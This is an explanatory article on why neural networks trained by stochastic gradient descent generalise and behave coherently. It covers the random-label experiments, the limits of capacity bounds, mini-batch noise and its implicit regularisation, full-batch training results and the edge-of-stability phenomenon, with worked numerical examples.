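# Why large neural networks trained by noisy updates behave coherently, and what remains unexplained

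## How networks are trained and what needs explaining

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The function has adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. They start at random values, and a training program changes them a little at a time to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. After enough changes, a good network also handles inputs that were not in those examples, often by what looks like a rule. The training program does not specify any such rule, and how training produces one is among the main open problems in the theory of deep learning (machine learning with networks of many layers).

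For $n$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, the loss is an average:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output and $\ell$ is the penalty for one example. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way against its slope, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far:

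$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slopes at each step from a small random sample of the data, called a mini-batch, because computing them over all the data would be slow.

### One update in numbers

A simple example is the model $\hat y = wx+b$, which has two parameters, $w$ and $b$. It is trained on four examples $(x,y)$: (1, 3), (2, 5), (3, 7) and (4, 9). These follow the rule $y=2x+1$, but the training program is given only the pairs. The penalty is the squared error, the starting values are $w=1$ and $b=0$, and the learning rate is 0.05.

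Suppose the first mini-batch holds (1, 3) and (3, 7). The model predicts 1 and 3, which are too low by 2 and 4, so the batch loss is (4 + 16)/2 = 10. The slope for $w$ is the average of $2(\hat y-y)x$, or −14, and the slope for $b$ is the average of $2(\hat y-y)$, or −6. Because both slopes are negative, the update raises both parameters. With a learning rate of 0.05, $w$ rises to 1 + 0.05 × 14 = 1.7 and $b$ to 0.3. The batch loss drops to 1.78, and the loss over all four examples drops from 13.5 to about 2.2. A learning rate of 0.2 would have overshot, to $w=3.8$ and $b=1.2$, and raised the batch loss to 17.7.

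All four examples together would have given slopes of −20 and −7. The other two examples alone give −26 and −8. The two batch gradients differ from the full gradient in opposite directions, and their average equals it. The difference between a batch's gradient and the full gradient is called mini-batch noise. The seed, a number that fixes a run's random choices, determines which batch comes first, as well as the starting parameters.

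Researchers check whether the model has learned the rule by trying it on test data, which are examples they kept out of training. Good performance on test data is called generalisation. For example, the right answer at $x=10$ is 21, and the model gave 10 before the update and gives 17.3 after it.

Language models are trained with the same loop. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the penalty is higher when it gave a lower probability to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 bit, and one eighth gives 3 bits. Practitioners usually replace plain SGD with variants such as Adam, which rescale the step but still use mini-batch gradients.

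### What "coherent" covers

People who call a trained network coherent may mean any of four things. The first is that it makes few errors on new data. The second is that its internal computation follows a rule, with identifiable parts carrying out identifiable steps. The third is that training runs from different seeds produce networks with similar abilities but different parameters. The fourth is that it behaves consistently, so it does not contradict itself when asked the same question twice. A network can have one of these properties without the others.

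Consistent behavior is the hardest to measure, and two recent attempts seem to disagree. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's errors into a part that recurs from sample to sample and a part that varies, and defines incoherence as the varying share. This share rose as models reasoned for longer. The effect of model size was mixed. In one model family, larger models had a lower share on easy questions and a higher share on the hardest, though the increase was noisy. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) put 175 short questions to each model 20 times and had a judge model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Leading chat models averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Models with extra training on one narrow kind of data did worse, some far worse.

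Much of the conflict comes from the definitions. A model that errs at random once in a thousand tries gets the worst possible score on Hägele and colleagues' measure, while a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets the best. Graham and colleagues deliberately exclude ambiguous questions and matters of taste from their test, so it catches only glaring contradictions. They do not claim that it proves the leading models coherent.

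### The random-label experiment

Theorists have studied low error on new data the longest. The traditional explanation is based on capacity, the range of functions that a model can represent. The straight line above has little capacity. If the four answers were 5, 3, 9, 7 instead of 3, 5, 7, 9, no line would pass through all the points, so when a line does fit four points, that is evidence of a real pattern. If networks were limited in a similar way, fitting the training data would also be evidence that they had found a real pattern.

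Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this directly. They took two image collections, CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images in ten classes) and ImageNet (1,281,167 images in a thousand classes), and replaced every training label with a random one, so a photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck". Then they trained the same networks again with the same settings. For CIFAR-10 they used small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers. Each had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters. For ImageNet they used the full-size Inception V3.

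| Network | True labels: training accuracy (%) | True labels: test accuracy (%) | Random labels: training accuracy (%) | Random labels: test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
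| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the networks had memorised the random labels and learned nothing useful for new images. Training took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure Gaussian noise. When the team corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of bad labels. The networks had evidently learned from the remaining signal and memorised the rest.

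The table shows runs without explicit regularisation, meaning measures that keep a model from fitting everything, such as weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero). With all such measures on, Inception V3 reached 77.84% accuracy on ImageNet test images, compared with 59.80% without them. But 59.80% is about 600 times the accuracy of guessing, and the same network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels when trained with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The one exception was the small AlexNet, which failed to converge on random labels with weight decay on.

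### Why capacity cannot be the explanation

For the small Inception network, the architecture, size, optimiser and settings were identical in the two runs, and test accuracy differed by 76 points. A quantity with the same value in both runs cannot account for that difference. This rules out the standard measures of capacity. One of them, Rademacher complexity, is the average success of a set of functions $\mathcal H$ at matching random labels $\sigma_i=\pm1$:

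$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(x_i)\right]$$

Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels, is close to 1, its maximum, for networks that fit such labels, so the resulting bound on test error is uninformative. Bounds based on VC dimension, the largest number of points that a set of functions can label in every possible way, are also uninformative for these networks. Uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training can change when one example changes, does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones.

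Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can produce any set of outputs for $n$ examples with $d$ input numbers each. The construction projects the examples onto a line and gives each one a hidden unit that switches on just before it. Setting the output weights in order along the line can then fit every example, because each weight affects only its own example and later ones. For CIFAR-10 images at the size used in the experiment, this takes about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as the tested networks had.

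Explanations that depend on the data are still possible. Perhaps SGD, given true labels, reaches only a small, well-behaved subset of the functions the network could represent. Theorists pursued this idea mostly through uniform convergence, which bounds the largest gap between training error and true error across a set of functions. They tried to shrink that set to the functions that training actually finds.

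Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that even this can fail. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits with a mini-batch of one. As the training set grew, test error fell but several published bounds rose. They then proved that, for a simple linear classifier, even the tightest possible uniform convergence bound is nearly worthless. Each input in their example has a few informative coordinates and very many noisy ones, and training adds both into the weights. On a new input the learned noise roughly cancels, so the classifier generalises. But if the sign of every noisy coordinate in the training set is flipped, the classifier gets every example wrong, even though the flipped set is as probable as the original. A uniform bound has to cover such sets, which makes it too loose to be useful.

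They trained a wide network to tell two concentric spheres apart, and it showed the same behaviour. They conjecture that deep networks learn functions that are simple on a large scale but irregular on a very small one. The proof applies to two-sided bounds on constructed examples, and it leaves open whether uniform convergence works with weight decay. Bounds for a compressed copy of a network can be smaller, but they apply to the copy rather than the original network.

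### Two puzzles

The classic puzzle, seen in the image experiments, is that a network with ample capacity to memorise its training data still generalises. Language models pose a different puzzle, because they are trained on most of their text only once or a few times and could not store it all.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much information a language model can store. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from, and counted the bits each model saved in encoding the strings. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, models memorised until they reached this capacity and then began to generalise. Double descent, in which test loss rises and then falls a second time, occurs at the same point.

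At that capacity, a model they mention, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, could store about 0.002 bits per training token. For comparison, a one-billion-parameter model in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) still had about 3.8 bits of surprise left per token. The capacity figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 bits per parameter for another family of small Transformers (the standard language-model architecture), which would leave even less room. A large model can store particular passages, but storage cannot be how it predicts text in general.

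When a model sees each text only once, every mini-batch is new to it. The training loss therefore already measures performance on unseen text, so the gap between training and test error is close to zero. We still need to explain why a lower average next-token loss brings usable skills, such as arithmetic or programming, even though only a tiny fraction of tokens in ordinary text depends on whether the model can add.

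Models with lower loss usually do better on benchmarks, but not always. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), benchmark results plotted against loss on held-out text fell on a single curve, even though the runs differed in size and in how they stretched the data. One of the two benchmark measures was itself a loss, on the text of the correct answer, so part of that agreement is built in, but the other was plain accuracy. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* reports models that ended the main phase of training with slightly higher loss than a related model but did noticeably better after further training on specific tasks. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a second training stage in which lower final training loss went with worse benchmark results, perhaps because the training text no longer resembled the tasks. *Capability Salience Vector*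 (2025) shows models with equal loss but unequal skills, and proposes giving some tokens more weight than others. These cases are exceptions to a fairly dependable trend, and neither the trend nor the exceptions have an agreed explanation.

The two puzzles are also starting to overlap. Fresh text is running short, and *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift towards many passes, or epochs, over a fixed collection. The more passes a model makes over its data, the more the classic puzzle applies to it as well. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the effect of repetition in models of 23 to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs in runs with up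 to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300.

### Why the update rule is not an answer

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network's architecture, data, objective and update equation are all explicit, and that an experimenter can record every parameter and gradient during training. Few sciences have such access to their subject. The paper attributes the difficulty of explaining networks to complexity rather than a lack of information. The ingredients interact nonlinearly across a huge number of dimensions, and researchers have not yet found a simple way to describe natural data.

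In the random-label experiment, the same equation drove both runs, but one network learned to recognise new images while the other learned nothing transferable. The equation alone therefore cannot explain the difference, and the explanation must involve what the updates do with the structure in real images and labels. For language models, the equation refers only to the probability the model assigns to the next token and has no term for arithmetic. Training a network shows what that network learns, but gives no reason to expect the same result from other data or another seed.

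*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) compares a network's parameters to the microscopic parts of a physical system. Physicists can describe the large-scale regularities of such a system without tracking each part. A comparable theory of training would predict test loss, or the emergence of a skill, from a few measurable quantities. Simon and colleagues believe that such a theory is already taking shape, but other researchers doubt that it will address the most important questions.

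## What mini-batch noise does to training

Mini-batch noise, the most obvious source of randomness in training, does so little harm partly because the errors in successive updates point in different directions and mostly cancel over many steps. Many theorists have also argued that the noise is useful because it pushes SGD towards solutions that generalise. That would help explain why, in the random-label experiment, networks with enough capacity to memorise their training data still learned to generalise when the labels were real.

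### How large the noise is

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$ alone. These single-example gradients scatter around the full gradient with covariance

$$\Sigma(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i g_i^\top-\nabla L\,\nabla L^\top$$

The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the variances of each parameter's slope, and the other entries measure how the slopes of two parameters vary together. The average of $B$ independent draws has covariance $\Sigma/B$, so quadrupling the batch size halves the typical error. Most training programs draw a batch without replacement, which multiplies the covariance by $(n-B)/(n-1)$. Mori and Ueda (2020) drop this factor in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement* because it is close to 1 for small batches, but it falls to zero when the batch is the whole dataset.

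In the line-fitting example, the four single-example slopes for $w$ at the starting point are −4, −12, −24 and −40. Their mean is −20 and their variance is 184. For batches of two, the formula gives a variance of 184/2 × 2/3, or about 61, for the batch mean. Calculating the variance directly from all six possible batches gives the same number.

An update multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so each step adds noise with covariance $\eta^2\Sigma/B$. To compare runs with different learning rates, theorists measure training time as the number of steps multiplied by $\eta$. One unit of this time contains $1/\eta$ steps. If their noises are independent, the covariances add up to

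$$\frac1\eta\cdot\frac{\eta^2\Sigma}{B}=\frac{\eta}{B}\,\Sigma$$

The ratio $\eta/B$ is often called the temperature of SGD, by analogy with the random motion of particles in a warm fluid. Mori and Ueda remark that some papers give the noise strength as $\eta/\sqrt B$ and others as $\sqrt{\eta/B}$. Both are right, because $\eta/\sqrt B$ is the typical size of the noise per step and $\sqrt{\eta/B}$ is its typical size per unit of training time.

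### The continuous approximation and the linear scaling rule

If the steps are small, a smooth random process can stand in for the jumps of SGD. The usual choice is a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

$$d\theta_t=-\nabla L(\theta_t)\,dt+\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{B}}\;\Sigma(\theta_t)^{1/2}\,dW_t$$

The first term is steady movement down the loss. The second term is the noise. In it, $dW_t$ is an increment of Brownian motion, which is Gaussian with variance $dt$ in every direction, and multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ makes its covariance proportional to $\Sigma$. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) uses a version in which the learning rate changes during training. The noise then depends on the current learning rate divided by the batch size, so lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, as is usual, also reduces the noise.

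Learning rate and batch size enter the equation only through their ratio, so doubling both and halving the number of steps should leave the path nearly unchanged. Practitioners call this the linear scaling rule.

Suppose the loss has an average slope of 0.3 along one parameter, single-example slopes have a standard deviation of 2, and both stay roughly constant. With a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 100, the parameter moves down by 3 in 100 steps. Each step adds independent noise of typical size 0.1 × 2/√100 = 0.02, which accumulates to 0.02 × √100 = 0.2 over the 100 steps. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size gives the same movement and the same accumulated noise in 50 steps. Doubling only the batch size would cut the noise over 100 steps to 0.14. For adaptive optimisers such as Adam, Simon and colleagues report a different rule, in which the learning rate grows with the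 square root of the batch size.

The linear rule fails when the learning rate gets too large. In a valley where the loss has curvature 10, a gradient step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − 10$\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.25 this factor is −1.5, so the parameter jumps back and forth across the valley and gets further away with each step. In the smooth equation, the distance shrinks to 8% of its value over the time of one step. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, stress that SDE models lack this instability, which sets in where the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$ and matters a great deal in practice.

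The SDE approximation has other weaknesses. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) cites direct comparisons in which SGD and a finely discretised SDE could behave differently when $\eta/B$ was large. Early SDE models also assumed that $\Sigma$ is the same everywhere, which is false. The equation also keeps a noise term that vanishes as the learning rate goes to zero at fixed batch size. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) notes that the simplest valid model in that case has no noise, and warns against using SDEs naively.

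The Gaussian assumption is doubtful too. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020) report tests in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* in which the noise looked Gaussian early in training with batches above 256, but not in general. They argue that this matters less than it might seem. When they replaced the random choice of examples with other random weightings, including Gaussian weights, and kept the covariance fixed, the networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. They also proved that, for linear regression, large batches with suitably matched noise obey the same error bound as small ones.

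### The shape of the noise

Mini-batch noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. In the line-fitting example, the slopes for $b$ have a variance of 5, compared with 184 for $w$, and the two are almost perfectly correlated, so more than 99.9% of the total variance lies along a single direction. At the exact solution, $w=2$ and $b=1$, every single-example gradient is zero, so the noise disappears.

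Every batch gradient in a large network is a weighted sum of the $n$ single-example gradients, so the noise can span at most $n-1$ directions. For the CIFAR-10 networks in the random-label experiment, this is fewer than 50,000 directions in a space of more than a million parameters. The noise also tends to be larger in directions where the loss is more curved. Wu and colleagues report that the noise covariance $\Sigma$ is partly aligned with the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Schmid and Murray give one reason for this. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model roughly matches the distribution of the data, the batch covariance is approximately $H/B$. This approximation fails for a model that fits noiseless targets exactly, because the loss is still curved there even though the noise is zero.

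### How fluctuations become a steady drift

Noise with an average of zero can still move the parameters consistently in one direction. Consider a loss with two parameters:

$$L(u,v)=\tfrac12\,(1+u^2)\,v^2$$

Every point with $v=0$ has zero loss, so the solutions form a line along the floor of a valley. The curvature across the valley is $1+u^2$, which makes the valley widest at $u=0$. If plain gradient descent reaches the floor at $u=2$, it stays there.

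Suppose noise now keeps $v$ fluctuating around zero with a variance of 0.01. The slope for $u$ is $uv^2$, and because $v$ is squared, positive and negative fluctuations both push $u$ towards zero. At $u=2$ the average slope is 0.02, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each step moves $u$ by about 0.002. The typical fluctuation in $v$ is 0.1, fifty times as large, but the fluctuations cancel over many steps while the changes in $u$ accumulate. After about 700 steps, $u$ has halved.

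For a general loss, Schmid and Murray follow the average parameters over many runs from the same start. To a first approximation, the average descends an effective loss:

$$L_{\text{eff}}=L+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}(CH)$$

Here $C$ is the covariance of the parameters across runs, and the trace adds up the curvatures, each weighted by how much the parameters fluctuate in that direction. The extra term moves the average away from sharply curved regions. Simon and colleagues compare it to the Itô correction, which in the mathematics of random processes is the steady drift produced when noise passes through a curved function.

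Schmid and Murray checked the prediction on a small network that separates handwritten zeros from ones. They trained 256 copies for 200 steps, each with different batches. Their equations predicted the average parameters to within the measurement error. Leaving out the fluctuations made this prediction worse, especially for smaller batches. With low or moderate noise, the equations also predicted the total variance to within 10%. With very small batches, the parameters developed heavy tails, meaning frequent extreme values, and the predictions failed. Schmid and Murray describe the noise's effect on the average path as small but significant, and they tested only small networks.

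### Label noise favours simple fits

The drift along the valley floor needs noise that persists there, but ordinary SGD loses its noise once the network fits every example. In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020) kept the noise going by adding a fresh random error to the label at every step, so the updates stay noisy even when the network fits the original labels perfectly.

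They studied squared-error loss and proved that a solution with zero training error is stable under this process only if, among neighbouring solutions with zero error, it minimises

$$R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)\big\|^2$$

$R$ is the average sensitivity of the network's outputs to its parameters. At zero training error it is also half the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so the result has the same form as in the valley example. The network first fits the data quickly, then moves slowly along the set of perfect fits towards lower $R$. The variance of the fluctuations is proportional to $\eta$, so the slope they produce is too. Each step moves the parameters by $\eta$ times that slope, so the drift per step is proportional to $\eta^2$.

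What low $R$ means depends on the model. Blanc and colleagues worked out three cases:

- In matrix sensing, the task is to recover a hidden matrix from a limited number of linear measurements, and label noise favours matrices of low rank, which have few independent rows. They tried a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 with 2,500 measurements. Training error fell to zero with and without label noise. Test error stayed high without it and fell to zero with it, though much later.
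- For a two-layer network with one input number, the favoured curves switch between bending up and bending down as rarely as the data permit. Trained on 12 points without label noise, networks produced wiggly curves that differed with the starting parameters. With label noise they came close to joining the points with straight lines.
- When a two-layer network with S-shaped units trains on a single example, each hidden unit ends up switched off or in one of two shared states, however many units there are.

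The theorem assumes smooth networks, so the case with the curves needed a separate argument because its units had a sharp kink. SGD without label noise did not find the simple solution in any of these experiments. Blanc and colleagues suggest that it might on data that are hard to fit, since adding label noise amounts to running SGD on a dataset with two contradictory copies of each example. Text is somewhat like such a dataset because the same words can have several continuations, but their proof doesn't cover text or the loss that language models use.

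### Diagonal networks favour sparse fits

Noise can also have a lasting effect when it shrinks to zero during training. In *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021) analysed a model that computes a weighted sum of its inputs but builds each coefficient from two parameters, $\beta_j=u_j^2-v_j^2$. All parameters start at the same value $\alpha$. There are more coefficients than examples, so many choices of $\beta$ fit the data perfectly.

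Without noise and with very small steps, $\alpha$ determines which fit training finds. A large $\alpha$ leads to the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which usually spreads the weight over all of them. A small $\alpha$ leads to the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to be sparse, with most coefficients at or near zero.

In this model a noisy step that raises $u_j$ by some percentage lowers $v_j$ by the same percentage. A rise of 10% and a fall of 10% multiply their product by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and so does the reverse. The product $u_jv_j$, which would otherwise stay at $\alpha^2$, therefore keeps shrinking, as if training had started from a smaller value:

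$$\alpha_{\text{eff},j}=\alpha\,\exp\Big(-2\eta\,s_j\int_0^\infty L\,dt\Big)$$

Here $s_j$ is the average square of input $j$, and the integral is the area under the loss curve. With $\eta=0.1$, $s_j=1$ and an area of 10, starting at 0.1 acts like starting at about 0.0135. A loss that falls slowly has a larger area under its curve, so slower training gives a sparser fit.

In an experiment with 40 examples and 100 coefficients, five of them truly non-zero, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) had lower error on new data than full-batch gradient descent over a range of starting values. A preference for sparse fits helps here because most of the true coefficients are zero. The proof uses a stochastic differential equation, a simplified noise covariance and a small learning rate.

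In diagonal networks, starting gradient descent from a smaller $\alpha$ also substitutes for the noise. It gives the same kind of sparse solution, although training takes longer because the slopes near zero are tiny. Blanc and colleagues similarly propose adding their penalty directly to the loss. Experiments are needed to determine whether realistic networks also have a substitute.

### Evidence that small batches generalise better

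The argument that mini-batch noise helps real networks began with comparisons of batch sizes. *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) traces much of it to Keskar and colleagues, who found in 2016 that large batches led to worse test results and to solutions where the loss curves more sharply. Later researchers narrowed the gap in test results with better training settings but often could not close it.

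Mori and Ueda varied the amount of noise without changing the batch size. They computed gradients on two independent batches and combined them as $a\,g_1+(1-a)\,g_2$. The combined gradient is still correct on average, but for $a>1$ its noise covariance grows by a factor of $a^2+(1-a)^2$. They used Adam and averaged ten runs for each setting.

| Network and data | Best ordinary batch size | Test accuracy (%) | Test accuracy at batch size 5,000 with added noise (%) |
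|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 88.05 | 88.26 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 600 | 61.40 | 61.53 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 900 | 90.17 | 90.35 |

Large batches with extra noise matched the best small batches, with differences about as large as the variation between runs. This is fairly good evidence that the noise itself gave small batches their advantage. More noise is not always better, though, since in two of the three cases the best batch size was well above the smallest one tried.

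### Full-batch training without noise

Geiping and colleagues tested whether training needs mini-batch noise. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, computing every gradient from all 50,000 images. They compared this with a well-tuned SGD run that used batches of 128 and took 117,000 steps over 300 passes through the data.

With the same settings and number of passes as SGD, full-batch training took only 300 steps and reached 75.42% accuracy on held-out images, compared with 95.70% for SGD. The researchers then gave it 3,000 steps and a gentler learning-rate schedule, with a peak of 0.4 instead of the 39 that the linear scaling rule would have called for. Next they clipped the gradient, which means shrinking any update whose gradient is longer than a fixed limit. With clipping, training loss fell to about the level of SGD, but test error was still around 6%, compared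 with 4% for SGD.

For the remaining gap they added a penalty. Earlier mathematical work had shown that SGD with a finite learning rate behaves approximately like smooth descent on a modified loss:

$$L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{b=1}^{m}\big\|\nabla L_b(\theta)\big\|^2$$

The sum runs over the $m$ batches that make up the dataset, and $L_b$ is the loss on batch $b$. In the line-fitting example, the two batch gradients, (−14, −6) and (−26, −8), have squared lengths of 232 and 740, which average 486. The squared length of the full gradient accounts for 449 of this, and the remaining 37 comes from the difference between the two batch gradients. For small random batches this remainder is about $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)/B$, so the penalty contains the temperature $\eta/B$ multiplied by a quarter of the total noise variance. This term steers training towards places where mini-batch noise would be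 small, even without random kicks.

Geiping and colleagues computed the penalty over fixed blocks of images that they never reshuffled. They also doubled the learning rate, which helped only when they used the penalty.

| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| SGD with the penalty | 117,000 | 95.81 |
| Full batch, SGD settings | 300 | 75.42 |
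| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| Full batch, longer training and clipping | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Full batch, clipping and penalty on blocks of 128 | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| Full batch, clipping and penalty on blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Longer training and clipping recovered more than 18 of the 20 missing points, so most of the gap was due to poor optimisation. The penalty and the higher learning rate recovered the rest. The penalty made almost no difference to SGD, as one would expect if SGD already has a similar bias.

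The runs in the table still had one source of randomness, the random flipping and cropping of images. Without flipping or cropping, the full-batch method reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its default settings and 90.07% after retuning. Geiping and colleagues then made ten altered copies of each image before training and kept them fixed. On this larger dataset, the full-batch method reached 95.11% with no randomness after the starting parameters were set, and SGD reached 95.20%. The full-batch method also matched or slightly beat SGD on two larger ResNets and a DenseNet. On VGG-16 it finished half a point behind, within the variation between runs.

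The experiments covered only common vision models, and the method is far too slow for practical use. Existing theory also did not guarantee that the penalty would work at such large step sizes. But a single counterexample is enough to show that good generalisation does not require mini-batch noise. Any theory that relies on randomness alone is therefore probably missing the main cause.

This is compatible with Mori and Ueda. Noise can lead a network to better solutions, and in this setting longer training, clipping and an explicit penalty can have the same effect. The penalty still depends on how much gradients differ between batches, so the information in the noise remains relevant without the randomness. Adding random numbers to the full gradient did not help. In one test, accuracy fell to 61.41%, although that run had only 300 steps.

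Simon and colleagues describe a wider belief among theorists that finite settings, possibly including batch size, mostly save money with some loss of performance. It would count against that belief if noise had a general benefit that nothing else could supply. The full-batch result removes one candidate for such a benefit.

### Noise when the data are fresh

These image experiments used many passes over the same data. A language model trained on most of its text only once has little gap between training and test loss for noise to reduce, and recent work on pretraining is mostly about how much noise a run can tolerate.

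*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports that with very small batches, even plain SGD, without momentum or weight decay, becomes competitive for training language models. According to the paper, the average gradient is large relative to the noise far from a minimum, so a small batch already gives a useful direction and a larger one wastes computation. Near a minimum, the gradient shrinks but the noise may not, so larger batches become worthwhile. The paper hypothesises that language-model training stays far from a minimum, and recommends the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully busy.

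Large developers still want big batches, because they can split them across many processors and finish sooner. The critical batch size is roughly the largest batch size that does not noticeably worsen the loss for a given amount of text. Engineers have often estimated it from the ratio of gradient noise to gradient. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, argues that this estimate needs strong assumptions, and measures the critical size more directly in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The critical size changed similarly over training in both. The team then trained OLMo 1B, an open language model, with batches that started small and grew as the critical size grew. The run used 43% fewer steps than the original and ended with slightly lower loss.

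## Why training with large steps follows a smooth average path

Full-batch gradient descent has no mini-batch noise, but its path is still jagged at practical learning rates because the steps are large. The parameters bounce between the walls of a valley, and the loss often rises for a while before it falls again. But the path averaged over many steps is smooth enough for a differential equation to predict.

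### The curvature limit

On the loss $L(x)=\tfrac12 Sx^2$, a valley with curvature $S$ and its floor at $x=0$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta S$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so the parameter crosses the floor at each step but lands half as far away. With a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, so a parameter that starts 0.01 from the floor is 1.17 away after 50 steps, and the distance keeps growing. The parameter approaches the floor only if the curvature is below $2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

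With many parameters, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and its direction is the first to become unstable as the step size $\eta$ grows. The standard proof that gradient descent lowers the loss at every step assumes that the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$, so one would expect it to stay there in successful training runs.

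### What happens in real networks

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness during full-batch training. In one run, a small fully connected network learned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01. The stability threshold, which is 2 divided by the learning rate, was therefore 200. Sharpness rose steadily to 200. The parameters then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, a little more at each step, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. But training did not diverge. Sharpness stayed near 200, and the loss kept falling overall despite many short rises.

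The team named the initial rise progressive sharpening and the later regime the edge of stability. They found both in fully connected and convolutional networks with various activation functions, and in a Transformer trained on text. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new threshold, so the larger learning rate had evidently been limiting it.

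Avoiding the edge would take many more training steps. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, the team trained an image network called VGG along an approximation to gradient flow, the smooth path gradient descent would follow if its steps were infinitely small. Sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable throughout, gradient descent would therefore need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, compared with the 329 steps it took at a learning rate of 0.16.

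### How the oscillation limits itself

A loss with two parameters shows what stops the divergence:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\,y\,x^2-\tfrac12\,y$$

The valley floor is at $x=0$ and the curvature across it is $y$. The floor slopes down as $y$ increases, so the valley narrows as training descends it. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step gives

$$x\to(1-0.1y)\,x,\qquad y\to y+0.05\,(1-x^2)$$

The process then runs in a cycle:

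1. While $x$ is near zero, $y$ rises by about 0.05 per step and eventually passes 20.
2. Above 20, $x$ changes sign and grows at every step, by 10% when $y$ is 21.
3. Once $x$ is larger than 1 in either direction, $y$ starts to fall. At $x=2$ it falls by 0.15 per step, and at $x=3$ by 0.4.
4. When $y$ drops below 20, the oscillation shrinks and $y$ can rise again.

Mini-batch noise can cause the same drift towards a wider part of the valley, but here the fluctuations come from the step size.

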